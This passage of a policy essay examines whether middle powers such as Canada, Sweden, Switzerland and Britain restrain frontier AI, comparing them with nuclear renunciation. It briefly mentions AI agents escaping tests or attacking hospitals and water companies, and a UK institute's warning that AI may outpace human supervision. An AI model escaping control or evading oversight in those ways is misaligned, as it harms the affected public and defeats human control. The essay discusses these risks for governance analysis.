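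Støre and Stubb hosted an online follow-up meeting on 28 October. Leaders from 31 countries took part, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, and Støre said they agreed that governments could not ignore the warnings about AI. Nine more countries had signed the call by then, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*.

Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, made the most concrete proposal, a pilot in which interested countries would share reports of serious AI failures, including near misses. He modelled it on aviation, where investigators study near misses to prevent crashes. Such a scheme could start small and would not need American approval, but developers, most of them American or Chinese, hold the best information about failures inside laboratories. A government can readily report that an AI agent attacked one of its hospitals,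 but it may never learn that the same agent escaped from a test the week before.

The hosts promised that experts from interested countries would do more work on ways to make AI safer and on possible international mechanisms. Romania's foreign minister, Dan Neculăescu, offered to contribute expertise to thematic groups.

### The Paris call

French President Emmanuel Macron, who had not signed the Nordic call at its launch, held his own meeting in Paris and online on 9 November, with about fifty participants. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists leaders from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Britain and Sierra Leone, along with the US treasury secretary, researchers and the heads of several AI companies. Macron afterwards claimed to have secured "commitments from everyone", as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel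 Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026).

Fewer governments signed than attended. The Canadian technology publication BetaKit names six: Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. It reports that ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Canada's Cohere. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The companies promised to publish the capabilities, limits and known risks of their advanced models, let qualified outsiders evaluate them, strengthen internal oversight and build shutdown mechanisms into their systems. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays when an AI system causes large-scale harm, including harm across borders. The companies and governments agreed to develop a common evaluation framework covering cyberattacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological,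 biological and chemical risks. They will publish the non-sensitive results in a shared public repository.

These promises are more specific than those in the Nordic call, and both companies and governments made them. But the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states might take different approaches to monitoring models.

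Most of the promises also resemble earlier ones. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google and Meta, promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a limit they had set themselves. The promises reported from Paris include shutting a system down when something goes wrong, but not holding back a dangerous model. The Paris call may still add something if the public repository lets outsiders compare companies and see which have stopped reporting.

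### Carney's middle-power argument

Mark Carney has emphasised the middle-power idea more than any other signatory. In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the old international order had ruptured. He argued that middle powers had to act together because a country without a seat at the table would be on the menu. He wanted different coalitions for different problems. On AI, he said Canada was cooperating with other democracies so that it would not have to choose between hegemons and "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest data centres.

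The argument suited Canadian politics. Carney had won the April 2025 election while Trump was imposing tariffs and talking about making Canada the 51st American state, and many voters wanted a leader who would stand up to him. The Nordic leaders describe their countries in similar terms. CTV News reported that at a Canada-Nordic summit in Oslo, Støre said the six countries "are not weak countries" and attributed their strength to determination and values.

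Seeing the country as a middle power allows two different AI policies, and Carney is pursuing both. One is to try to bind stronger powers with common rules. The other is to build the country's own technology so that it depends less on them.

Carney proposes a global body for "technological stability" to set common rules. At the G7 summit in June he likened a forum for AI standards to the Financial Stability Board, according to an OpenAI executive quoted in Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*. The G20 countries created that board after the 2008 financial crisis, and Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, which agree on standards and apply them through their own laws. For example, it publishes a list of banks whose failure could damage the world economy, and national regulators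 require those banks to hold more capital. The board cannot force anyone to comply, so it depends on members that have large banks and want the standards to work. The United States and China are both members.

The OpenAI executive, Chris Lehane, said that participants hoped AI standards would also help their countries keep access to frontier models. Losing access was a practical worry in the month of the American cut-off of Anthropic's models. OpenAI sells such models, so Lehane had an interest in presenting the forum this way. If he was right, Canada wanted standards partly so that it could keep buying frontier AI.

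At home, Carney's government has concentrated on building and adopting AI. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have regulated risky systems, lapsed in January 2025 under his predecessor. Carney appointed Evan Solomon as AI minister that May, and Solomon then said the government would focus less on warnings and regulation and more on economic benefits. Canada also has a programme, begun in 2024 and worth up to C$2 billion, to expand domestic computing power.

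Canada has sought partners for this policy among the countries that later backed the Nordic call. Canada and Norway agreed to explore work on frontier models with safety as a basic design principle, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026). They also aim to speed up AI adoption by cutting bureaucracy. Canada's Prime Minister said the purpose was to build capacity and reduce dependence, and that Norway might join the Sovereign Technology Alliance. In April, ministers also discussed Finland's possible participation in the alliance, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026).

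Hymans's theory of nuclear choices would predict this combination from a "sportsmanlike nationalist", who wants independent technology but not the weapon. Carney speaks of Canada in roughly these terms. The theory is less helpful for AI because AI has no clear line between civilian and dangerous uses. A Canadian reactor could make electricity without making a bomb, but the capabilities that make a Canadian frontier model useful might also make it dangerous.

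### What the signatories have done at home

The cooperation signatories have announced since September sets no limits on their own developers, computing sites or purchases. Three days after the Paris meeting, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore closer work on computing infrastructure, military AI and the testing of advanced models. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* mentions safety and security risks but proposes no restriction on building or buying AI. In a November letter, Finland and Estonia asked for investment in European frontier models.

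The Nordic and Baltic countries are also focusing on capacity. A forum of officials, companies and researchers met in Copenhagen on 6 November and agreed on 17 recommendations. New Nordics AI's *Pohjoismaiden ja Baltian maiden yhteinen tekoälyfoorumi esittelee suosituksia tekoäly-yhteistyön tiivistämiseksi* (2026) highlights five, including reducing critical dependencies, spreading AI in health care and simplifying rules to create a common regional market.

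These agreements do not rule out that a signatory has restrained itself, since a ministry could have tightened its purchasing rules quietly. But a government that wanted to set an example would have good reason to publicise the change. The AI Act already binds EU members, but it cannot be a result of the call, which came two years later.

Middle powers could adopt several modest limits without anyone else's consent. Norway could refuse to buy AI for its public services from any company that denied access to independent evaluators. Canada could attach the same condition to publicly funded computing power. A government with cheap electricity could connect new data centres to the grid only if their operators agreed to report very large training runs. None of these measures would stop an American laboratory, but they would require the signatories to give something up, so they would be better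 evidence of restraint than another declaration.

### Pooling access to markets

LaForge and Orr propose that middle powers pool access to their markets and make it conditional on testing and audits. A developer that wanted to sell a frontier model in any member country would have to meet the group's conditions. This would apply the logic of the Brussels effect to a larger and more varied set of countries, most of which have too few customers to impose conditions alone.

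A hypothetical example shows why the size of the group matters. Suppose a developer makes €10 billion in profit a year, including €200 million from Canada and €3 billion from a coalition that includes Canada and the EU. If Canada alone required testing and audits that cost €500 million a year, the developer would save €300 million a year by leaving Canada. If the whole coalition required them, the developer would stay, because leaving would lose it €2.5 billion a year.

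The calculation works best for demands that cost little compared with the sales at stake. Testing, audits and incident reports probably qualify, especially since Anthropic and OpenAI already promised some of them in Paris. But a company that believes its survival depends on the next model would rather lose Canadian and European customers than abandon the training run and fall behind its rivals.

Middle powers also have to withstand retaliation, which can be hard, as Canada's digital services tax shows. The tax was aimed mainly at large American technology companies. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over it, and two days later Carney's government dropped it, a day before the first payments were due. A coalition could make its members more willing to resist, because Washington would have to punish many countries at once. But Washington could also use a threat or a private deal to get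 the most exposed member to leave. That member would regain unrestricted access to the models while the others went without, so every government would have some reason to leave.

The group therefore needs rules that members can keep without giving up too much. It could first apply its tests to government purchases and later extend them to private sales. It could also let a company sell in every member country after one approved audit, which would make joining attractive to developers as well as countries.

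Pursuing technological independence could help this plan or undermine it. As in the EU, a threat to exclude foreign models is more credible when there is a domestic alternative, such as models from Cohere or Mistral. But matching frontier models would take far more money than most middle powers have committed. By common industry estimates, a one-gigawatt data centre costs around US$50 billion, more than thirty times Canada's C$2 billion programme. Governments that spent on that scale would also have a reason to sell their own models quickly, and might become less willing to test them strictly.

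Middle powers could fund independent testing instead of building their own frontier models. Testing requires computing power and skilled researchers, but far fewer of these resources than a frontier laboratory needs. A joint testing centre would make countries less dependent on what developers say about their own models, without adding another competitor to the race. But it would not give them a domestic substitute if the United States cut off access again, which is the risk that most worries supporters of independence.

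### The Vassal's Wager

Alex Amadori and colleagues go much further in *Modelling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (2025). They argue that if superintelligence is possible, a race to build it would leave middle powers dependent on others for their security. A middle power could neither keep up nor stop the race alone, so it might ally itself with a superpower and hope for the best, a strategy they call the "Vassal's Wager".

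The wager succeeds only if four conditions are met. The chosen superpower must win the race. It must do so without setting off a ruinous war, since a rival facing permanent defeat might attack first. It must keep control of the AI systems it builds. It must also respect the independence of its smaller ally when that ally cannot defend itself. Even if each condition had an 80 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones had been met, the wager would succeed only about 41 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent each, the figure would be 66 per cent. These percentages are only illustrations, since nobody can estimate the real ones with much confidence.

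In a companion paper, *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Amadori and colleagues propose a coalition as the alternative. Its members would agree not to pursue superintelligence, would check one another's compliance, and would put increasing pressure on states outside the agreement. The aim is to deter anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence.

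Much depends on whether AI could give one country unchallengeable power. If progress is slower, or other countries can copy new capabilities within a year or two, relying on the United States for AI looks more like an ordinary alliance, with ordinary disadvantages. Swedish and Swiss history gives that view some support. Both countries gave up nuclear weapons while an American-led alliance protected much of Europe, and both kept their independence. Supporters of the coalition can reply that the Soviet Union limited what the United States could do in those years, and that Europeans could still have resisted American demands. They can add that neither limit would remain after one country had won a race to superintelligence.

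The objection about leverage is harder to answer here than for pooled markets, because exclusion from middle-power markets would not deter a government that expected superintelligence to bring it lasting dominance. The coalition would instead have to withhold things that developers need for training, and its potential members vary greatly in what they control.

| Economy | What it could withhold | Signed the Nordic call at launch? |
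|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | The machines that print the most advanced chips | Yes |
| Germany | Mirrors and lasers for those machines | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Data-centre sites and investment | Yes |
| Norway | Data-centre sites with hydroelectric power | Yes |
| Japan | Chipmaking chemicals and equipment | No |
| South Korea | High-speed memory for AI chips | No |
| Taiwan | Manufacturing of most advanced AI chips | No |

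Together these economies could seriously disrupt the supply of new AI chips, although existing data centres would keep running. Middle powers therefore have more leverage than their lack of frontier laboratories suggests. But Taiwan and South Korea, whose leverage would take effect fastest, depend on American military support against China and North Korea. Norway, Germany and the Netherlands rely on the United States through NATO. In the 1960s Sweden could not defy Washington over nuclear weapons without endangering its supply of American arms. Joining a coalition against superintelligence would carry a similar risk for countries far more exposed than Sweden was.

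Norway would have to reverse its existing policy before it could threaten to cut supplies for chips and AI. On 6 May 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure those supply chains, and the Norwegian Government (2026) presented this as a way to strengthen ties with key partners.

Deterrence also requires an agreed trigger. Coalition members would have to recognise, and agree, that a company was approaching superintelligence before it succeeded. The Nordic call's proposals for verification and capability thresholds are a small step towards this. But an institution with no access to American or Chinese laboratories would have to rely on signs such as chip purchases, electricity use, leaks and the behaviour of models already on sale.

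Here the programme of technological independence conflicts with restraint. A coalition whose members were racing to build their own frontier models could hardly threaten others for doing the same, unless it capped its own work well below the level it wanted to prohibit. Canada and its partners could offer to give up a joint frontier programme in return for limits on everyone else's. A possible precedent is Sweden's double-track policy of the 1960s, which used the country's nuclear option as a bargaining tool. But the great powers took Sweden's option seriously, whereas the middle powers' programme would first have to come close enough to the frontier for Washington and Beijing to want it stopped.

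## Sweden and Switzerland on AI today

Neither Sweden nor Switzerland has limited frontier AI in a way comparable to its decision not to build nuclear weapons. Both governments want more AI and more computing power, and neither country has a developer near the frontier. Sweden was closer than Switzerland to building a bomb in the 1960s, but Switzerland has gone further in AI. Its two federal universities have trained a general-purpose model from scratch on a public supercomputer.

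### Sweden's plan to reach the top ten

The Swedish government presented *Sweden's AI Strategy* (Government Offices of Sweden, 2026) on 20 February 2026, with the goal of making Sweden one of the world's ten leading AI nations. In it, Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson and Erik Slottner, then the minister for public administration, also appeal to national identity, but in favour of speed. They describe a country that has always adopted new technology quickly, from telephone exchanges to the IT companies of the 2000s, and write, "Applying the brake when facing the future has never been a recipe for success".

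The strategy mentions existential risk once, in a passage about helping people use AI. The government writes that such concerns need to be taken seriously. In response, it offers guidance, information and public education, but proposes no limit on the models themselves.

In Brussels, Sweden has pressed for later and simpler rules. In June 2025 Kristersson called for a pause to parts of the EU's AI Act, objecting that they would take effect before common technical standards existed. The strategy repeats this argument, and ministers claim that Swedish proposals influenced the simplification package of late 2025, which became the Digital Omnibus. If so, Sweden helped to postpone the Act's high-risk rules, though not its rules for frontier models. Kristersson was trying to delay restrictions on a technology, unlike Tage Erlander, who delayed a weapon in the 1950s.

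Sweden's government is spending little on AI by frontier standards. etn.se's *Regeringen vill upprusta vår AI* puts the budget at about half a billion kronor (roughly US$50 million) a year from 2026 to 2030. Each year's budget is about a thousandth of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, and it has to cover test environments, computing power and a shared "AI workshop" for public agencies, among other things. According to Realtid's *AI-strategin pressas av näringslivet*, the government wants Sweden to excel at using foundation models, the large models on which other products run, rather than compete in building them. A planned Swedish-language model will build on existing models, the Greek news site Dnews reports.

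Private investors are spending far more on Swedish computing sites. Microsoft announced 33.7 billion kronor in 2024, and in 2025 the Canadian investment firm Brookfield announced up to 95 billion, mainly for a site at Strängnäs, west of Stockholm, with a planned capacity of 750 megawatts. If each chip and its cooling need 1.5 kilowatts, the site could run 500,000 chips. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a training run using all of them would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 14 hours. Sweden could therefore host frontier training without a frontier developer of its own.

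The Swedish government wants the country to lead Europe in computing capacity and to host one of the EU's planned gigafactories, provided that financing and sufficient energy are available. Ebba Busch, then deputy prime minister, told a summit in New Delhi in February that the Nordic countries were already building AI gigafactories, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sweden lauds India's inclusive AI, eyes deeper collaboration* (2026).

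### A new government and no new Thorsson

Kristersson's coalition lost its majority in the September 2026 election, but he returned to office on 4 December after the Centre Party changed sides. His four-party government holds 136 of 349 seats and relies on the Sweden Democrats, a right-wing populist party outside the government, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Kristersson wird erneut Regierungschef in Schweden* (2026). Boursorama's *Le nouveau gouvernement suédois veut relancer la croissance* lists faster long-term growth, tax cuts, business-friendly reforms and rearmament among the government's priorities.

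Elisabeth Thand Ringqvist, the new enterprise minister, is responsible for AI. According to Cavling's *Nya näringsministern*, she called it the government's most important issue, on a par with cutting emissions, and said it must influence all the government's work. She did not say whether she wanted to restrict it. Giving responsibility for AI to the enterprise minister suggests that the government still sees it mainly as a source of growth.

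Sweden was the only Nordic state missing from the Finnish president's list of leaders who launched the September call for control of frontier AI. The country had held an election eight days earlier, and the outgoing government may have been reluctant to commit its successor. Nine more countries had signed by late October, so Sweden may have joined since, though signing would not limit AI there.

No Swedish party, trade union or civic organisation is known to have campaigned against frontier AI in a way comparable to the campaign of Inga Thorsson's women's federation against the bomb. The closest is the People's AI Commission, a critical initiative that the information-security expert Fia Ewald helped to start. In Realtid's *Tunga experter sågar regeringens AI-strategi*, she objects that the government lumps very different technologies together, has little evidence for the gains it promises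 and treats social development as a contest between countries. Her complaint is about how Sweden adopts AI, and it would still apply if frontier development stopped. A few Swedish academics, such as the mathematician Olle Häggström, have warned for years about losing control of advanced AI, but they lack the leverage of Thorsson, who sat on the governing party's board and could threaten to split the party.

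Industry has put more visible pressure on the strategy. AI Sweden, a national centre for applied AI, said the planned measures would not be enough to reach the strategy's goals. The founders of four technology companies wrote that the annual budget, which they put at 479 million kronor, matched an average funding round for one young AI company.

Unlike in Thorsson's day, the Swedish government now has no plan of its own that a campaign could stop. Opponents of frontier AI would have to ask for a law against something American companies do, or fight the permit for a data centre. The new government needs votes from outside its own parties on almost everything, which might help opponents if a party made limits on frontier AI one of its demands.

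### Switzerland's case-by-case regulation

In February 2025 Switzerland's Federal Council decided to regulate AI mainly by amending laws sector by sector, rather than passing a general AI law like the EU's. It would ratify the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, and make the changes to Swiss law that the convention required. Rules for all sectors would cover only matters central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. The Federal Council asked for a draft by the end of 2026, along with a plan for non-binding measures such as industry agreements.

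The convention mainly binds public authorities and lets states choose how to deal with private companies. It excludes national defence and sets no limit on training. The Federal Council also said its decision aimed to strengthen Switzerland's position as a centre of innovation. So the government has chosen to regulate lightly, and it protects people more from particular uses of AI than from dangerous models.

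Swiss citizens can try to go further through popular initiatives, which need 100,000 signatures within 18 months. Supporters of the "Internet Initiative" have until 3 September 2027 to collect theirs. The entrepreneur Guido Fluri launched it with politicians from six parties, from the right-wing Swiss People's Party to the Greens, according to Watson's *Volksinitiative gegen Desinformation lanciert*. The initiative would require large social media platforms, search engines and AI providers to analyse and limit the risks of their services, including sexual violence, cybercrime and the manipulation of democratic decisions. More than a dozen public figures backed it in August, as Conzett (2026) reported in *Druck auf Bundesrat wächst*.

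A second initiative would make digital security a constitutional duty of the state. Its backers cite cyberattacks, misuse of data and dependence on foreign providers, according to SRF's *Die Schweiz soll im digitalen Bereich sicherer werden*. Petra Gössi, a member of parliament's upper house, has proposed a motion to protect copyrighted work from AI developers. None of these proposals would stop anyone from building a more powerful model. The Internet Initiative has much broader party support than the nuclear ban had in 1962, but its demands are much more modest.

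### What Apertus can and cannot do

Apertus, the Swiss public model, was built by researchers at ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and appeared in September 2025 (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). The larger version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Training used up to 4,096 chips on the Alps supercomputer and took about 6.74 × 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), two-thirds of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released two months earlier, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

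The team estimates that 4,096 chips could repeat the run in about 90 days. Alps has 10,752 chips in all, which allows a rough estimate of the most Switzerland could do with its own machine.

| Training run | FLOP | Multiple of Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 6.7 × 10^24 | 1 |
| All of Alps for 90 days | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 |
| All of Alps for a year | 7.2 × 10^25 | 11 |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 5 × 10^26 | 74 |

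The two Alps figures are optimistic because they assume that every chip works as efficiently as in the original run and that no other scientist uses the machine. Even under these assumptions, running Alps for a year would provide only about a seventh of the computation used to train a leading model of mid-2025.

Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, handles images and audio as well as text. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads of Apertus and some real uses, but also weaknesses on key tasks that limit its competitiveness. Version 2.0 is in training for release in 2027. Imanol Schlag, a project leader, says it will be the largest model that the Swiss infrastructure can train, according to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*. By the arithmetic above, it could exceed the EU threshold.

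The developers of Apertus restricted themselves in some respects. They left out material from websites that had opted out of AI training, even where they had copied it before the owners objected. They also designed the model to comply with the AI Act's data rules although Switzerland is outside the EU, a small example of the Brussels effect. But they released the model and its training methods for anyone to download and modify, and nobody can withdraw a model released that way. They tested whether it could help with weapons and found no reason to delay the release, but those tests did not cover resistance to "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards. This matters little for a model well behind the frontier, but it would matter more if a later version had dangerous capabilities.

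### Neutrality and the Geneva summit

Switzerland will host the next world AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. According to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*, the summit's two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and progress, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* gives the motto as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The government hopes for partnerships, projects and shared roadmaps. Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reports that the budget is about 6 million francs and that, to save money, there will be no meeting of heads of state and government.

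Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who proposed that middle powers pool access to their markets, want these countries to arrive in Geneva with a common safety agenda and set international red lines for frontier AI there, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Ministers and officials could negotiate red lines, but they would find it harder to settle disputes or announce commitments that require sacrifice without leaders present.

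Swiss officials justify the summit by Geneva's place in diplomacy. President Guy Parmelin called the city "the epicentre of multilateralism" when he announced the event (Swissinfo, *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Albert Rösti, the minister in charge of communications, called it "the natural home for this work" because of its international organisations, scientific institutions and diplomatic missions. Neither man mentioned neutrality in these remarks, though it helped to make Geneva a place where rivals meet. Both presented Switzerland as a host or mediator, and a mediator has some reason not to adopt limits that one side would resent.

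The argument for independent capability comes from the engineers. Schlag says Switzerland needs its own model because access to foreign AI is not guaranteed, and the American cut-off of Anthropic's models in June gave him a recent example. Supporters of a Swiss nuclear bomb once argued for self-reliance too, but they appealed to neutrality, while Schlag appeals to access and openness.

Neutrality appears by name in the charter that guides Apertus's answers. Under the charter, the model should avoid taking sides too soon, so that it and the user can act as intermediaries, and should support humanitarian efforts while keeping "principled neutrality". It should also leave final control with humans and show no interest in power or self-preservation. Swiss identity shapes the model's behavior in this case but does not restrain anyone from building a model.

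Sweden has even less reason to use the argument from neutrality now that it has joined NATO. Its AI strategy uses the word "neutral" only in "technology-neutral", to describe good regulation. The government calls AI a strategic resource for defence and describes cooperation with NATO as essential. Under the strategy, AI should also help to protect "freedom of action", a Cold War phrase that in the 1960s meant keeping the option of building a nuclear bomb.

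### What either country could renounce

Neither Sweden nor Switzerland is showing restraint by the first of the three tests, because neither could train a frontier model soon. Sweden has the electricity, but its government has not committed the money. Switzerland has the researchers but too few chips. It needs chips from the American company Nvidia, much as it once needed foreign uranium. In January 2025 the United States published export rules that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to Switzerland, but not to Sweden. The Trump administration dropped the rules that May, before they took effect.

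Sweden's preference for using AI over building it does no better on the other two tests. Nobody has shown that voters or campaigners produced it, so it looks like a judgement about cost and where Swedish companies can compete. It also hasn't stopped a training run that would otherwise have happened.

Sweden and Switzerland could therefore renounce only what they can supply. Sweden could refuse grid connections or planning permission to sites meant for the largest training runs, or allow such runs only after an independent safety review. This would be the closest parallel to its nuclear history, in which the choice of civilian reactors determined whether it could build a weapon. A developer could move the run to Norway or Finland, so a common Nordic rule would be more effective than a Swedish one. Switzerland could restrict frontier research at the Zurich offices of companies such as Google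 and Anthropic, though the researchers could also move. It could also set a level of dangerous capability above which it would not release a public model for download, and Apertus 2.0 is an early opportunity to do so.

The two governments could also join other countries that lack a frontier developer in promising not to train or host superintelligence. In 1961 Östen Undén proposed a similar pledge among states without nuclear weapons. An AI pledge would prevent nothing at first, and companies already at the frontier could ignore it. But it would be easiest to make now, before the new Swedish data centres open and local jobs and tax revenue come to depend on what they train.

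## Britain, a middle power that hosts a frontier laboratory

Britain could lose more from a limit on frontier AI than Sweden, Switzerland or most of the countries behind the Nordic call. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, so British rules could apply to people now building frontier models. But DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent company, which could move the work abroad. Labour promised binding rules for frontier developers before it won power in 2024 but has not introduced them. In late 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham began to press for an international agreement instead.

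### A London laboratory with an American owner

DeepMind began as a London start-up in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, a research group based in California. The combined laboratory has researchers on both sides of the Atlantic, and Google provides its chips, data centres and money. Britain therefore has much of the expertise behind a frontier model but little of the hardware, and it would struggle to host more. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports waits of fifteen years for some data-centre projects and industrial electricity prices three times as high as in America.

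A cap on training runs inside Britain would change little, because Google can train its models elsewhere. A rule on work done by people in Britain, such as a licence to design or supervise very large runs, would affect DeepMind directly. Google could respond by giving its next model to its Californian teams, but it would lose time and probably some senior researchers who didn't want to move. That gives Britain some leverage, which would shrink as Google hired elsewhere. The Swedish government had more control over its weapons programme, which could not continue without public money.

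DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same, according to the Labour peer Hunt in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. A British limit that took effect only when the United States adopted an equivalent would fit that position, but it would leave the decision to Washington.

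Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, has argued that Britain already has an effective ban on superintelligence. He told an event at Labour's autumn conference that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this an overstatement. A developer that copies material without a licence risks a lawsuit from the owners, but no law forbids training a model.

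Copyright law also has little effect on training abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Narayan's point about energy and data centres is sounder, but it describes something Britain cannot do rather than something it has chosen not to do.

### From Bletchley to the missing bill

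In November 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The United States, China and more than twenty other countries signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) recalled Alan Turing and argued that no place was more fitting for the meeting. He presented Britain as both a scientific pioneer and a country that could bring rivals together to seize AI's opportunities and keep people safe, but neither role required Britain to limit its own AI development.

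The summit's most lasting result was the AI Safety Institute, which the government launched on 2 November 2023. It grew out of a taskforce that spent four months building a team to evaluate frontier models, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The institute tests models for chemical, biological and cyber risks, and also tests their ability to manipulate people and the strength of their safeguards. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes it as the only well-resourced body of its kind. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

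The institute depends on developers for access to their models, because it is not a regulator and cannot demand a model or stop a company from releasing one. Developers have given it access partly because its testers find weaknesses that the companies want to know about. In 2026 it was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. This access gives Britain knowledge that other middle powers lack, but it also gives the government a reason for caution, because it might lose the access if it restricted these companies severely. Cavanaugh and Singer regard the access as valuable for both national security and growth.

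Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". More than a year after the election, the government had not introduced such a bill. A Labour supporter of a ban blamed "competing priorities" in a LabourList article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had meanwhile launched a plan to spread AI through the economy and public services. In 2025 the government renamed the testing body the AI Security Institute. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) links the new name to a wider move by governments from safety towards innovation and competition.

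Campaigners also blamed industry lobbying and American pressure. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* recounts that Parliament had spent much of the time it gave to AI on copyright, which it debated during the passage of a separate data bill. These explanations are compatible, and nobody has shown which mattered most.

### Burnham's conversion

When Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026, he appeared to have little interest in AI. He has said he had to be persuaded to give AI its own cabinet minister. A week after taking office he posted a video captioned "Can AI build a train?", which many people in the technology industry mocked. The Greek site enikos.gr, citing Politico, reports that one official thought Burnham had not cared about AI at all when he arrived.

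By September Burnham was promising the UN General Assembly that Britain would lead the way to a global agreement on AI. Britain still did not join the Nordic-led call, and it was not among the governments reported to have signed the Paris call in November. Burnham may have wanted to save his effort for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He said at Labour's conference that he would use the presidency to develop a "new global code".

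Narayan announced some domestic measures in early October, including better cyber defence. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI* (2026) describes a government commitment to consider how to use legislation to require reports of serious AI incidents, which is weaker than the plan for mandatory reporting often credited to him.

Burnham used much stronger language on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the House of Commons' committees. He warned that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point at which AI systems could build their successors without human control. He relied on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), in which the institute's directors stressed how unsure they were but thought that, if nothing changed, AI might improve faster than people's capacity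 to supervise and restrain it.

The institute had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then were improving faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Politico's sources say Burnham had asked the institute to set out its gravest concerns in time for the hearing. The request doesn't make the concerns less serious, but it means the letter cannot count as an independent cause of his change of mind.

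Burnham proposed four principles: humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should benefit the public. He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" based on them at its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked the AI Security Institute to work on international technical standards. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, welcomed the initiative the next day, according to the Egyptian outlet elbalad.news.

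### Whom the plans would bind

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by the AI Security Institute | In operation since 2023 | Nobody, since companies take part voluntarily |
| Rules for the most powerful models | Promised in 2024, no bill | A handful of developers |
| Reporting of serious AI incidents | Government considering legislation | Not settled |
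| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Government bill | Essential services, data centres and IT providers |
| Artificial superintelligence bill | Private member's bill, without government support | Anyone developing or running superintelligence in Britain |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for November 2027 | Governments that agree to it, in a form not yet settled |

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the firmest of the government's plans, but it mainly covers the victims of attacks. It would require organisations to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours and would increase the penalties for those that don't. If an AI agent broke into a water company, the company would have to report the attack, but a laboratory that had lost control of the agent would have no duty to report the escape, at least on ITPro's description of the bill.

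The principle of human control could support a real limit on AI development. The institute's letter says there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If developers must be able to notice failures and step in, they should hold back from building such systems while nobody can show that they will be able to do so. Burnham has not drawn that conclusion. He has asked companies to be transparent and responsible, but has not proposed a limit on training or a power to stop it.

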